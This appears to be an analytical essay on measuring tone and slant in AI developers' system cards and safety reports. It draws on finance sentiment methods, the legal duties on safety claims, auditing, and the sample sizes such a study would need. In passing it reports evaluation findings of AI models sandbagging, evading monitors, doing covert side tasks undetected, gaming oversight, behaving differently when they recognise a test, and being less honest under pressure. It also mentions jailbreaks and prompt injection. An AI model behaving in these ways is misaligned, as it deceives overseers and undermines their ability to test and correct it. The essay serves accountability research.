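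Critics that June accused Anthropic both of overstating risks and of understating them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Amodei's "ridiculous fear-mongering" had brought on the ban. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that the government had acted because Anthropic downplayed a reported way around Fable's safeguards. Both could be right, because a developer gains most if readers believe that its model is extraordinarily powerful and also under control, and so has a reason to exaggerate both.

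Tone analysis of a whole document would miss opposite slants in its sections. In an invented report with two sections of 1,000 words each, the section on the model's abilities has 15 more negative words than positive ones because it dwells on attacks and weapons, while the section on safeguards has 15 more positive words than negative ones. The report's overall tone is zero, so it looks balanced. A reviewer would have to score the sections separately and look for unusually negative language about abilities and unusually positive language about safeguards.

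### The Financial Times word count

The *Financial Times* has made the best-known attempt to measure how alarming AI companies sound. It published the results in June 2026, and many readers saw them in a reprint, Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). The newspaper collected official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. It counted terms connected with risk, regulation and restrictions, such as "harmful", "dangerous" and "misaligned", and used sentiment analysis to compare how positive the texts were overall.

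The newspaper reported that in 2026 such terms made up 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words and 0.6 in every 1,000 of OpenAI's.

| Word | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| risk | 336 | 30 |
| safeguard | 121 | 33 |
| vulnerability | 128 | 10 |

Both companies' communications were positive in tone overall, though Anthropic's were somewhat less so. The share of risk and regulation terms in Anthropic's texts had fallen by roughly half since the same period of 2023.

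An eightfold difference is far too big to be an accident of the word list, and it shows that the two companies present themselves very differently. It is much weaker evidence of slant in either direction, because the count doesn't adjust for the facts and so measures tone, not abnormal tone. Mythos could find serious security flaws, and a company launching such a model would have to write about vulnerabilities more than a company launching a better image generator. The words on the list also serve different purposes. "Safeguard" is usually reassuring, and "vulnerability" in an announcement about Mythos may well describe something the model is good at finding.

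The halving since 2023 fits the commercial explanation. Anthropic had far more customers by 2026, and the newspaper connects the softer language with the growing popularity of the company's tools. But the share could also have fallen because a company with more products publishes more product announcements, which dilute the warnings. Suppose a developer publishes 50,000 words in one year, including 500 risk words, and 100,000 words three years later, again with 500 risk words. The share falls by half although the developer has warned just as often. Counting risk words in only one type of document, such as policy essays, would separate the two explanations.

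The analysis also found large differences within one company. An Anthropic news item from April 2025 about rare behaviours such as sabotage had about three times as much negative language as Amodei's essay. A document's topic can evidently affect its tone as much as its author's mood does.

The newspaper analysed what companies and their leaders tell the general public, not their safety reports. Those statements are closer to an earnings press release than to a 10-K. Developers might be gloomier in their system cards, as listed companies are in their annual reports, but the analysis didn't test this. Law partly explains the difference in finance, and the law on safety reports is new and much less extensive.

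### Legal duties on what a safety report claims

Five regimes bear on such claims in December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Rule on statements | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Almost identical | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
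| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Developers justify a release to the regulator and must not mislead it when it requests information | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US consumer protection law | In force; investigation under way | No deceptive practices | Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |
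| White House Accord | Voluntary | None among the published deadlines | Nobody | None |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models. The full text is in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved, all of which can go in a system card.

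The law forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The rule defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's control. Much of a typical system card is about other topics, such as bias or bad medical advice, which the rule doesn't cover.

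The earlier invented example shows what the rule might catch. A new model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and its predecessor refused 96. Suppose all the requests were for help with biological weapons.

- Reporting the new score as 96 is a false statement. It breaks the law if the difference is material and nobody made an honest and reasonable mistake.
- Calling the model "highly robust" because the team assumed, without checking, that most of the failures were grading errors is honest overconfidence. The team acted in good faith, so the case would turn on whether failing to check was reasonable.
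- Moving the drop to an appendix because a customer was about to sign is strategic optimism. The figure is there for anyone who reads far enough, so the attorney general would have to argue that the summary was misleading all the same.

Motive matters in the last case because it could defeat the good-faith defence, but a tone score isn't reliable evidence of motive. Other parts of the law may be more useful for establishing it. A developer that redacts a report must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Testimony from someone who saw a manager move the drop to the appendix would be much better evidence of motive than an unusual number of positive adjectives.

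On paper, the rule forbids misleading statements that overstate catastrophic risk as well as those that understate it. If a developer knowingly invented a danger to advertise its model, as Altman implied Anthropic was doing, that could also break the law.

The rule may encourage silence. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a company can avoid any risk of making a misleading statement by not discussing catastrophic risk at all. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, which no law requires. It is less of a worry for system cards, because large developers have to summarize their assessments somewhere. But they could still write the shortest and flattest summary that complies. A careful lawyer would probably prefer that, and the summary might score well for neutrality in a tone analysis.

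New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026. The act copies California's rule on misleading statements almost word for word, including the good-faith exception, and rules out private lawsuits. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), New York differs from California in requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, letting a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, and not protecting whistleblowers. In both states, the prohibition on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller developers, but only large developers can be fined for misleading statements.

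The European Union relies more on private reporting to a regulator. Under its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. The public may get only a summary. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches, including misleading answers to its requests for information. A developer writing mainly for a regulator who can ask follow-up questions has less to gain from a positive tone.

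The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices of any kind. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC's standard is in one way stricter than California's, because good faith is no defence. The agency must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, but it doesn't need to prove intent. It is less certain that the FTC can act on claims in system cards, since few consumers read them. An advertisement that repeats such a claim would be an easier target.

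### The Accord's outside auditors

Companies write more carefully in a 10-K partly because of external audits, and AI developers will soon face something also called an external audit. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Its commitments are voluntary, or "morally binding", as reported in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

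The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work.

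The deadlines cover controls and don't require anyone to compare the claims in a system card with the evidence. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models without looking at how the company describes the results. So far, the Accord's auditors have neither a defined object to audit, as financial auditors have in financial statements, nor a long rulebook for judging it.

AI auditors may also lack supervision. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit them. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and would probably benefit from an accreditation scheme, but the question is a good one. Accountants who audit listed American companies answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's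 accreditation. They also want disclosure of auditors' financial ties to the companies they assess, standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, since an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient.

Auditors have incentives too. If an auditor's summary sounds more reassuring than the audit's findings, it repeats the positive bias instead of correcting it. Brundage and colleagues add that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its model, whereas last year's financial accounts don't change after the auditor signs them.

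### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public on 19 November 2026 makes securities law easier to apply to its safety reports. Rule 10b-5 already applied when it sold shares privately, but the buyers were relatively few and could ask questions before investing. Now anyone can buy the shares, and courts generally presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has said in public. Shareholders can therefore sue as a group without showing that each of them read the misleading statement. The rule can cover a system card because it isn't limited to SEC filings.

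The safe harbour covers predictions, so it would not protect Anthropic's claims about things that have already happened. Its September system card made one such claim when it reported that certain misbehaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If a figure like this in a future card was wrong and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue. They would have to show that the error was material, that someone at Anthropic knew about it or was reckless, and that it caused their loss.

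Judgements are harder to attack than statements of fact. "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", from Anthropic's August risk report, is an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about documents for a share sale, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect. This rewards the way Anthropic wrote the August report, with a stated likelihood followed by a list of limitations, and gives the company's lawyers a reason to lengthen that list.

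California's maximum fine for a misleading statement is about a thousandth of one per cent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale. Liability for the sale documents is stricter, because buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The safe harbour doesn't apply to statements made in connection with an initial public offering. If a material untruth about safety in those documents caused the shares to fall a tenth below the offer price, the buyers' losses would come to about $8 billion.

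Anthropic's chief executive and chief financial officer will certify its 10-K but still won't certify its system cards, and the accountants still won't audit the test results. But investors may be able to compare what Anthropic tells them about a model's risks with what the system card says, which would be a new check.

The listing also strengthens the incentive to reassure. Anthropic's share price now reacts to news every day, and the people who write and approve its safety reports probably own shares. The company released Fable 5.2, with a system card, ten days before the sale. Huang and colleagues found somewhat higher abnormal tone before large share issues, so that card is an obvious one to examine. However, their evidence was weak and came from companies that were already listed.

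Finance research therefore gives no clear prediction of how Anthropic's tone will change. Fear of lawsuits should make the cards more guarded, while concern for the share price should make them more positive. Both could happen at once, with more warnings in the body of the card and a more positive summary at the front. Researchers could compare Anthropic's cards from before and after the listing with those of developers that were already part of listed companies, such as Google and Meta. But with only one newly listed developer and a handful of cards a year, they would be unlikely to find convincing evidence. Anyone who tracks Anthropic's tone over time should allow for a possible break in November 2026. If the cards become more negative after that, the cause could be more dangerous models or more careful lawyers.

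## Safety vocabulary that reverses the meaning of tone words

Comparing system cards across years or developers requires a tone score that means the same thing in a safety report as in a 10-K. The finance word lists don't provide one, because Loughran and McDonald sorted words by what they usually mean for a company's prospects. In a safety report, many of those words describe an attack, and it is good news when an attack fails.

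### Words that change sign

The thirty most common negative words in the 10-Ks that Loughran and McDonald studied include "unable", "failure", "limitations", "critical", "against" and "difficult". Their examples of positive words include "achieve", "improve" and "efficient". These choices are sensible for companies, since a borrower that is unable to repay is in trouble and a factory that has achieved its target is doing well.

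Two invented sentences from a report on hacking tests show the problem. "The model was unable to complete the attack" has one negative word, "unable", though it reports the result the safety team hoped for. "The model achieved full control of the network" has one positive word, "achieved". Each sentence is eight words long, so a page of sentences like the first would have a tone of −12.5% and a page like the second +12.5%, giving the more dangerous model the more positive score.

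Other words lose their tone in safety reports rather than reversing it. "Limitations" is a routine heading in technical reports, and a conscientious developer will write more under it than a careless one. "Against" appears wherever a developer describes a defence, because it introduces the threat.

"Critical" can also be a name, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where it is a level of dangerous capability under the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2, which are not on any tone word list. Ten mentions of "Critical" in 1,000 words would lower the tone by one percentage point, while one standard deviation of abnormal tone in Huang and colleagues' press releases was 0.68 points. OpenAI's reports could therefore score as much more negative than Anthropic's just because of the threshold names. A program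 can avoid this by deleting those names before it counts, just as it should delete "Best Buy" so that "best" isn't counted as a positive word.

Negation is harder to fix. The finance method checks for it only before positive words, but safety reports contain many negated negative words, because the best result of many safety tests is finding no problem. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI reports no evidence that its model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

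Extending the negation check to negative words would be of limited help. The current rule, set out in the University of Notre Dame's *10X Summaries*, looks for a word such as "not" within four words of a positive word. In the first passage in the table below, "critical" is the fifth word after "not", so the program would miss the negation. The university also warns that most important negations are too subtle for most algorithms to catch.

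### Eight passages scored by hand

The first three passages come from Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and the other five from OpenAI's card of the same month. The word-list score is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words. It counts only the words that Loughran and McDonald named in their 2011 paper and other forms of those words. The safety score is +1 if the passage is good news about the model's safety, −1 if it is bad news, and 0 if neither.

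| Passage | Listed words | Word-list score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1" | critical (−) | −1 | +1 |
| "Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models" | none | 0 | −1 |
| "negative affect in deployment is almost entirely driven by task failure" | negative (−), failure (−) | −2 | 0 |
| "make sure Astra is robust against jailbreaks found in previous testing periods" | against (−) | −1 | +1 |
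| "make it much more difficult for users to jailbreak" | difficult (−) | −1 | +1 |
| "GPT-6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol" | none | 0 | −1 |
| "Astra is our first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" | critical (−) | −1 | −1 |
| "Astra achieved a substantial improvement where robustness climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%" | achieved (+), improvement (+) | +2 | +1 |

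(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Monitorability is how easily people or programs can spot misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.)

The two scores have the same sign in two of the eight passages. In three passages, the list scores a working defence as negative. The passage about "negative affect" gets the lowest score, but it describes the model's apparent distress when it fails at a task, which has little to do with danger to anyone else. Across all eight passages, the list's scores total −4 and the reader's total +1.

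The two zeros worry me more than they might seem to warrant.

Loughran and McDonald treat "increase" and "decrease" as ambiguous because their meaning depends on whether revenues or costs come next. Much of the new information in a system card comes in such comparisons. In its September card, Anthropic expresses less confidence about alignment by rating the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low". A count of good and bad words would barely change, because the two ratings differ only by the word "very".

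A program using the complete list might find more matches, such as "severity" in the first passage. Anyone repeating the exercise should first check each word in the current edition of the University of Notre Dame's master dictionary. The safety column is one interpretation, and some of its scores are arguable. For example, "make sure" describes the purpose of a test rather than its result, so another reader could reasonably score that passage 0.

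These passages illustrate the problem but can't give an error rate, because they were easy to find and suit the argument. A random sample of about 400 sentences would estimate the rate with a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, or somewhat more because sentences from the same card resemble one another.

### What to record about each sentence

*Loughran McDonald-SA-2020 Sentiment Word List* (Terblanche and Marivate, 2021) presents a South African version of the finance lists, built after the original lists were tried on headlines from 808 articles about the energy company Sasol and matched words in only 37% of them. Adding words is a good way to fix that gap, but it doesn't help with "critical", which is good news in one passage above and bad news in another, so neither a positive nor a negative label would fit both.

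The invented sentences "The safeguard failed to stop the attack" and "The attack failed to get past the safeguard" share most of their words but have opposite meanings, so a measure for safety reports can't rely on words alone. It has to assess each sentence and record what it is about, whether it reports something good or bad for safety, and how strongly the developer states it.

The obvious targets are the model's capabilities, its safeguards, the tests and the company. "Less honest under pressure" doesn't fit any of these well, so the table adds the model's behaviour as another target.

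| Target | What counts as good news for safety | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The model can do less | Reaching the Critical level (bad) |
| Behaviour | The model acts more honestly or stays within its instructions | Less honest under pressure (bad) |
| Safeguard | Attackers find it harder to defeat | More difficult to jailbreak (good) |
| Test | Nothing by itself | "These evaluations were deliberately created to be difficult" (neutral) |
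| Company | Nothing by itself | "Corrected a minor error" (neutral) |

The last example is from the list of corrections in Anthropic's June card. Remarks about the company, whether candid or self-congratulatory, need a separate count. Otherwise, a developer could raise its safety score by praising its own diligence.

Descriptions of ordinary capabilities are mostly neutral about safety too. Anthropic describes its model as having "improved capabilities for novel mathematical and scientific reasoning" and as more "cost-efficient" than its predecessors. The finance list would count "improved" as positive, and also "efficient" if the program splits words at hyphens. Neither description is about safety unless the developer connects the capability to a danger.

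Readers may disagree about whether a sentence reports good or bad news. For example, Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Annotators shouldn't have to settle that disagreement, so they need a "disputed" label, and anyone who uses the measure should report how often annotators chose it.

Strength matters because a developer can report good and bad news accurately but use stronger words for the good. The safety overview at the start of OpenAI's card uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times. Seven of these describe a safety improvement, such as "significantly more robust", and one describes the rise in cyber capabilities. The other two concern the cost of monitoring and the company's own investigations. The overview uses neither word for the drop in monitorability, though it gives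 the drop its own numbered heading. This may be fair if the improvements were large and the drop was small. A reviewer would have to check the results to find out, and the labels would help identify which ones to check.

The European Central Bank study similarly used a GPT model to determine whether each sentence implied that risk was rising or falling. A safety version would need more questions, but the score could be just as simple: the number of good-news sentences minus the number of bad-news sentences, divided by the total number of sentences about the model's safety.

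### Building the measure and testing it

Nobody should trust such labels until people have tried to apply them independently. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Draw sentences at random from the summaries and technical sections of cards by at least five developers.
2. Replace the names of companies, models and thresholds with neutral ones, and supply the sentences on either side for context.
3. Write instructions with examples, try them on a small batch, and revise them where people disagree.
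4. Have two or more people label a fresh batch without seeing each other's answers or any computer score.
5. Measure their agreement, settle the disagreements, and only then train or prompt a program to reproduce the labels.

Hiding developers' names helps keep annotators from marking down a company they distrust, though anyone who follows the field may recognize a developer from its tests. At least some annotators also need to know enough about security to tell a serious result from a trivial one.

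Raw agreement can mislead, since two people who label most sentences "neutral" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of sentences on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 20 sentences:

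| | B: good | B: neutral | B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| A: neutral | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| A: bad | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

They agree on 7 + 4 + 5 = 16 sentences, so p₀ is 0.80. Chance agreement is (8 × 8 + 6 × 6 + 6 × 6) / 400 = 0.34. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70.

The agreement is decent, and all four disagreements are about whether a sentence is neutral, so nobody has mistaken good news for bad. But 20 sentences are far too few, because the 95% margin of error is about 0.27 either way. With 500 sentences and the same pattern of answers, it would shrink to about 0.05.

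The same formula can measure agreement between a program and a person. For the eight hand-picked passages scored earlier, the sign from the finance list matches the reader's 25% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.12.

The final test should cover only developers whose reports were not used to build the measure. Otherwise the program may do well by recognizing a developer's habits. Larcker and Zakolyukina's test had the same weakness with individual executives. A program trained on OpenAI's cards might associate "Critical" with cyberattacks, then misread reports from a developer that labels its thresholds with numbers. Researchers can train on all but one developer, test on that one, and repeat this for each developer.

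Researchers should publish the program's accuracy for each developer separately. An average of 90% could hide 97% for one company and 75% for another, and a ranking of the two would partly reflect the program's mistakes. If the program is a language model, researchers should also check whether it favors reports from the company that made it.

Pairs of edited sentences are an easy extra check on a scoring program. Changing "was unable to complete the attack" to "completed the attack" should reverse the score, while changing it to "could not complete the attack" should leave the score unchanged. A program that fails these checks should not be used to score a 200-page card.

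Even a good measure of tone will need rechecking, because safety vocabulary changes quickly. Six days after publishing its September card, OpenAI renamed and rewrote a section to distinguish "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", in which it acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. The second is worse, but a program trained on older cards would have no data on either term.

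### Hedges as candour and as evasion

In a safety report, a high count of hedges such as "might" and "possibly" could mean that the developer is being frank about what it doesn't know, or that it is obscuring bad news with qualifications.

The effect of a hedge depends on whether it qualifies good news or bad news. OpenAI writes that the risk of its model evading monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks", where "may" weakens a reassurance. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". Here "weak" and "may" soften a warning. A measure should therefore count these two kinds of hedge separately, and a report whose hedges are mainly on bad news deserves a closer look.

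It may still be honest. A model that can hide its actions when testers ask it to won't necessarily do so unprompted, so Anthropic could be right to call the evidence weak.

Annotators could also record whether a developer follows a hedge with a reason for its doubt, and whether it does anything about it. "We cannot rule out that the model recognized the test" is candid if the next sentence reports a second, better-disguised test, but closer to evasion if it says only that the developer considers this unlikely. Anthropic admits "some uncertainty" in its judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, and says it is releasing Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

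No simple rule will handle every case. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and its score fell within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated people as targets. These are good reasons, but they also mean that a worrying score is not counted as a finding.

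A reviewer could check whether a developer that discounts bad scores from saturated tests also discounts good ones. OpenAI's card presents saturation as an achievement when it reports that Astra "saturated robustness at 99.99%" on one set of attacks, although OpenAI did retire some older tests because recent models had saturated them. The meaning of "saturated" therefore also depends on what the test measures, and a near-perfect score on an easy defence test is weaker evidence than it sounds.

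Developers can also add hedges after a card is published. In its September revision, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A word count would score the revised card as more negative because of the word "failures", though the warning reports no new failure. Researchers should save dated copies of the cards and note which version they scored.

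### A close reading of 75 company documents

Some slant can't be detected in individual words or even individual sentences. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, looked for it by reading. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. After removing marketing and irrelevant pages, they had 75 documents: 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages. They finished collecting in July 2025.

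The study uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some arrangements of power seem natural. One researcher drafted a set of codes, such as "Enforcement Limitations" and "Cautious Innovation", and refined them with a second researcher. Both then tested the content codes on further batches of documents, and the first researcher applied the finished set to all 75 documents.

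De and colleagues found that the companies described safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. They presented themselves as the natural experts through named committees and comparisons with nuclear power and aviation. They welcomed regulation in principle but asked for it to be light, or "surgical" in Anthropic's word. They also described safety as a process that never ends.

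A tone score would miss most of this. "Safety is a shared responsibility" contains no obviously slanted word, yet a company that repeats it often enough tells readers not to expect it to take the blame. The study also makes hedges harder to interpret. OpenAI's statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" can be read as candor or, as De and colleagues read such statements, as a justification for releasing models and fixing them afterwards. They also argue that talk of unpredictability gives companies leeway for failures.

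The study has clear limits as a measurement. De and colleagues call their readings situated and not generalizable. Their account of the method gives no agreement statistic, so it is hard to tell how many of the same themes another pair of readers would have found. They also set out to examine corporate power critically, and readers more sympathetic to the companies might have taken the invitations to collaborate at face value. They selected documents by search ranking, and most were closer to press releases than to system cards. The study also doesn't compare the companies' claims with test results, so it can describe how they frame safety but can't show that the framing is more favourable than the evidence.

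De and colleagues suggest quantitative text analysis as a complement. They have posted their documents and codebook online, so other researchers could have two people code the same 75 texts independently and calculate kappa for each theme. If the coders agree on a theme as elusive as diffuse responsibility, a program might eventually learn to find it. Otherwise, a program trained on one coder's labels would only reproduce that coder's opinion.

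## What the tone of a safety report should be compared with

To judge whether a report is too positive, a reviewer needs a tone measure that handles safety vocabulary correctly and an estimate of how positive the evidence allows the report to be. Huang and colleagues estimated this for companies with a regression on 13 facts across 14,475 press releases. Nobody can do the same for safety reports at present, because there are far too few reports and developers' test results aren't comparable enough. Narrower comparisons avoid much of this problem, but each can mislead in its own way.

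### Test results in place of earnings

Earnings mean roughly the same thing at every listed company, because accounting rules define them and an auditor checks them. No such rules exist for tests of AI models, so each developer decides which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish.

Even results for the same model on the same benchmark can differ. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 213 published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks. For 202 of them, the publisher had left out at least one of two basic settings, how random the model's answers were and how long they could be. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the same set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A regression that used the lowest score would predict a much less positive tone than one that used the highest.

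Sometimes it isn't clear which model a result belongs to. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", but *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that customers connect to dated versions of the model, and the card doesn't identify the one that OpenAI tested. The safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, that happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one outside tester's index. Testers disagreed about whether to count the older model's answers.

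Developers also change their tests between reports. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says it replaced the model that grades one set of tests, so the results "may look slightly different from past system cards". It also stopped reporting part of an outside benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. It explains that the dropped part covered attacks by users rather than third parties, but it gives no reason for replacing the grader. Even when such changes are well explained, they stop a researcher from tracking these numbers from card to card like a company's profits.

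A model may behave better when it recognises a test. This problem has no equivalent in finance, where measuring a company's earnings doesn't raise them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model scored high enough that, by Anthropic's definition, awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the card hardly estimates whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. If it made the model look better, an expected tone based on those results would be too positive, and a slanted report could pass as normal.

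The best candidates for fundamentals are tests that an outsider runs on every developer's models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs such tests for hacking skills. The Decoder reported its results on expert-level tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher could build a regression on a handful of such scores.

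The sample could also support only about a handful of variables. In a regression on 60 reports, 13 variables of pure noise would on average appear to explain 22% (13/59) of the variation in tone. The 13 variables in Huang and colleagues' regression explained 4.41%.

### How many reports the method would need

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of size r between abnormal tone and later bad news, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent reports needed is approximately

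n = (2.8 / atanh r)² + 3

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors a result must reach to be significant, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of reaching it. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, atanh, converts correlations to a scale on which their standard error is always about 1/√(n − 3). It barely changes small correlations.

| Correlation | Independent reports needed |
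|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,134 |
| 0.10 | 782 |
| 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.35 | 62 |
| 0.50 | 29 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be stronger than any link Huang and colleagues found between abnormal tone and later earnings or cash flow. Their strongest result had a t-statistic of −3.16 in a sample of 14,475, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.026. Detecting a correlation that small would take about 11,400 reports.

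The leading developers have published far fewer reports than that. Anthropic released at least ten system cards in 2026. The bibliography of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five of them, for Opus 4.6, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The others cover Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.2. Anthropic also published risk reports in February and August. OpenAI released at least four cards, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra. As a rough guess, adding earlier years and the other large developers might bring the total to between 60 and 100. With 60 reports, a researcher could expect to detect only correlations of about 0.35 or more, roughly 13 times the correlation in the financial research. Adding the many thousands of model cards on Hugging Face wouldn't solve this, because many of them, even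 among the most popular, describe no safety tests.

Reports by the same developer aren't independent either. OpenAI writes in its GPT-5.5 card that the model "performs on par with" its predecessor and that regressions in most categories aren't statistically significant. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI also calls the model "on par with" an earlier one and says minor regressions have "low statistical significance". A developer reuses its template and many of its tests, and some of the same people probably write each card. A twelfth card from OpenAI therefore adds less information than a first card from another developer.

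There is a standard correction for this. If each developer contributes m reports, the effective number of reports is about

n / [1 + (m − 1) × c₁ × c₂]

where c₁ is the correlation in tone between two reports by the same developer, and c₂ is the same thing for bad outcomes. Take 60 reports, 12 from each of five developers, with c₁ at 0.6 and c₂ at 0.5 (invented figures, but not extreme ones). The effective number is 60 / 4.3, or about 14. The smallest correlation that the researcher could reliably detect would then be about 0.69, and hardly anything in the study of corporate language is that strong.

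The comparisons below require less data because they don't involve predicting tone with a regression. Each is between a text and another account of the same AI model or its predecessor.

### The summary against the report's own tables

Comparing a summary with the tables in the same report holds the model, the tests, the publication date and the developer constant, so it isolates the developer's choice of what to stress and how to word it.

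The June card, for example, includes Anthropic's tests of how often prompt-injection attacks succeeded in three settings. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the safeguards then in use, when the models could reason before acting.

| Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% |
| Operating a computer | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% |
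| Browsing the web | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

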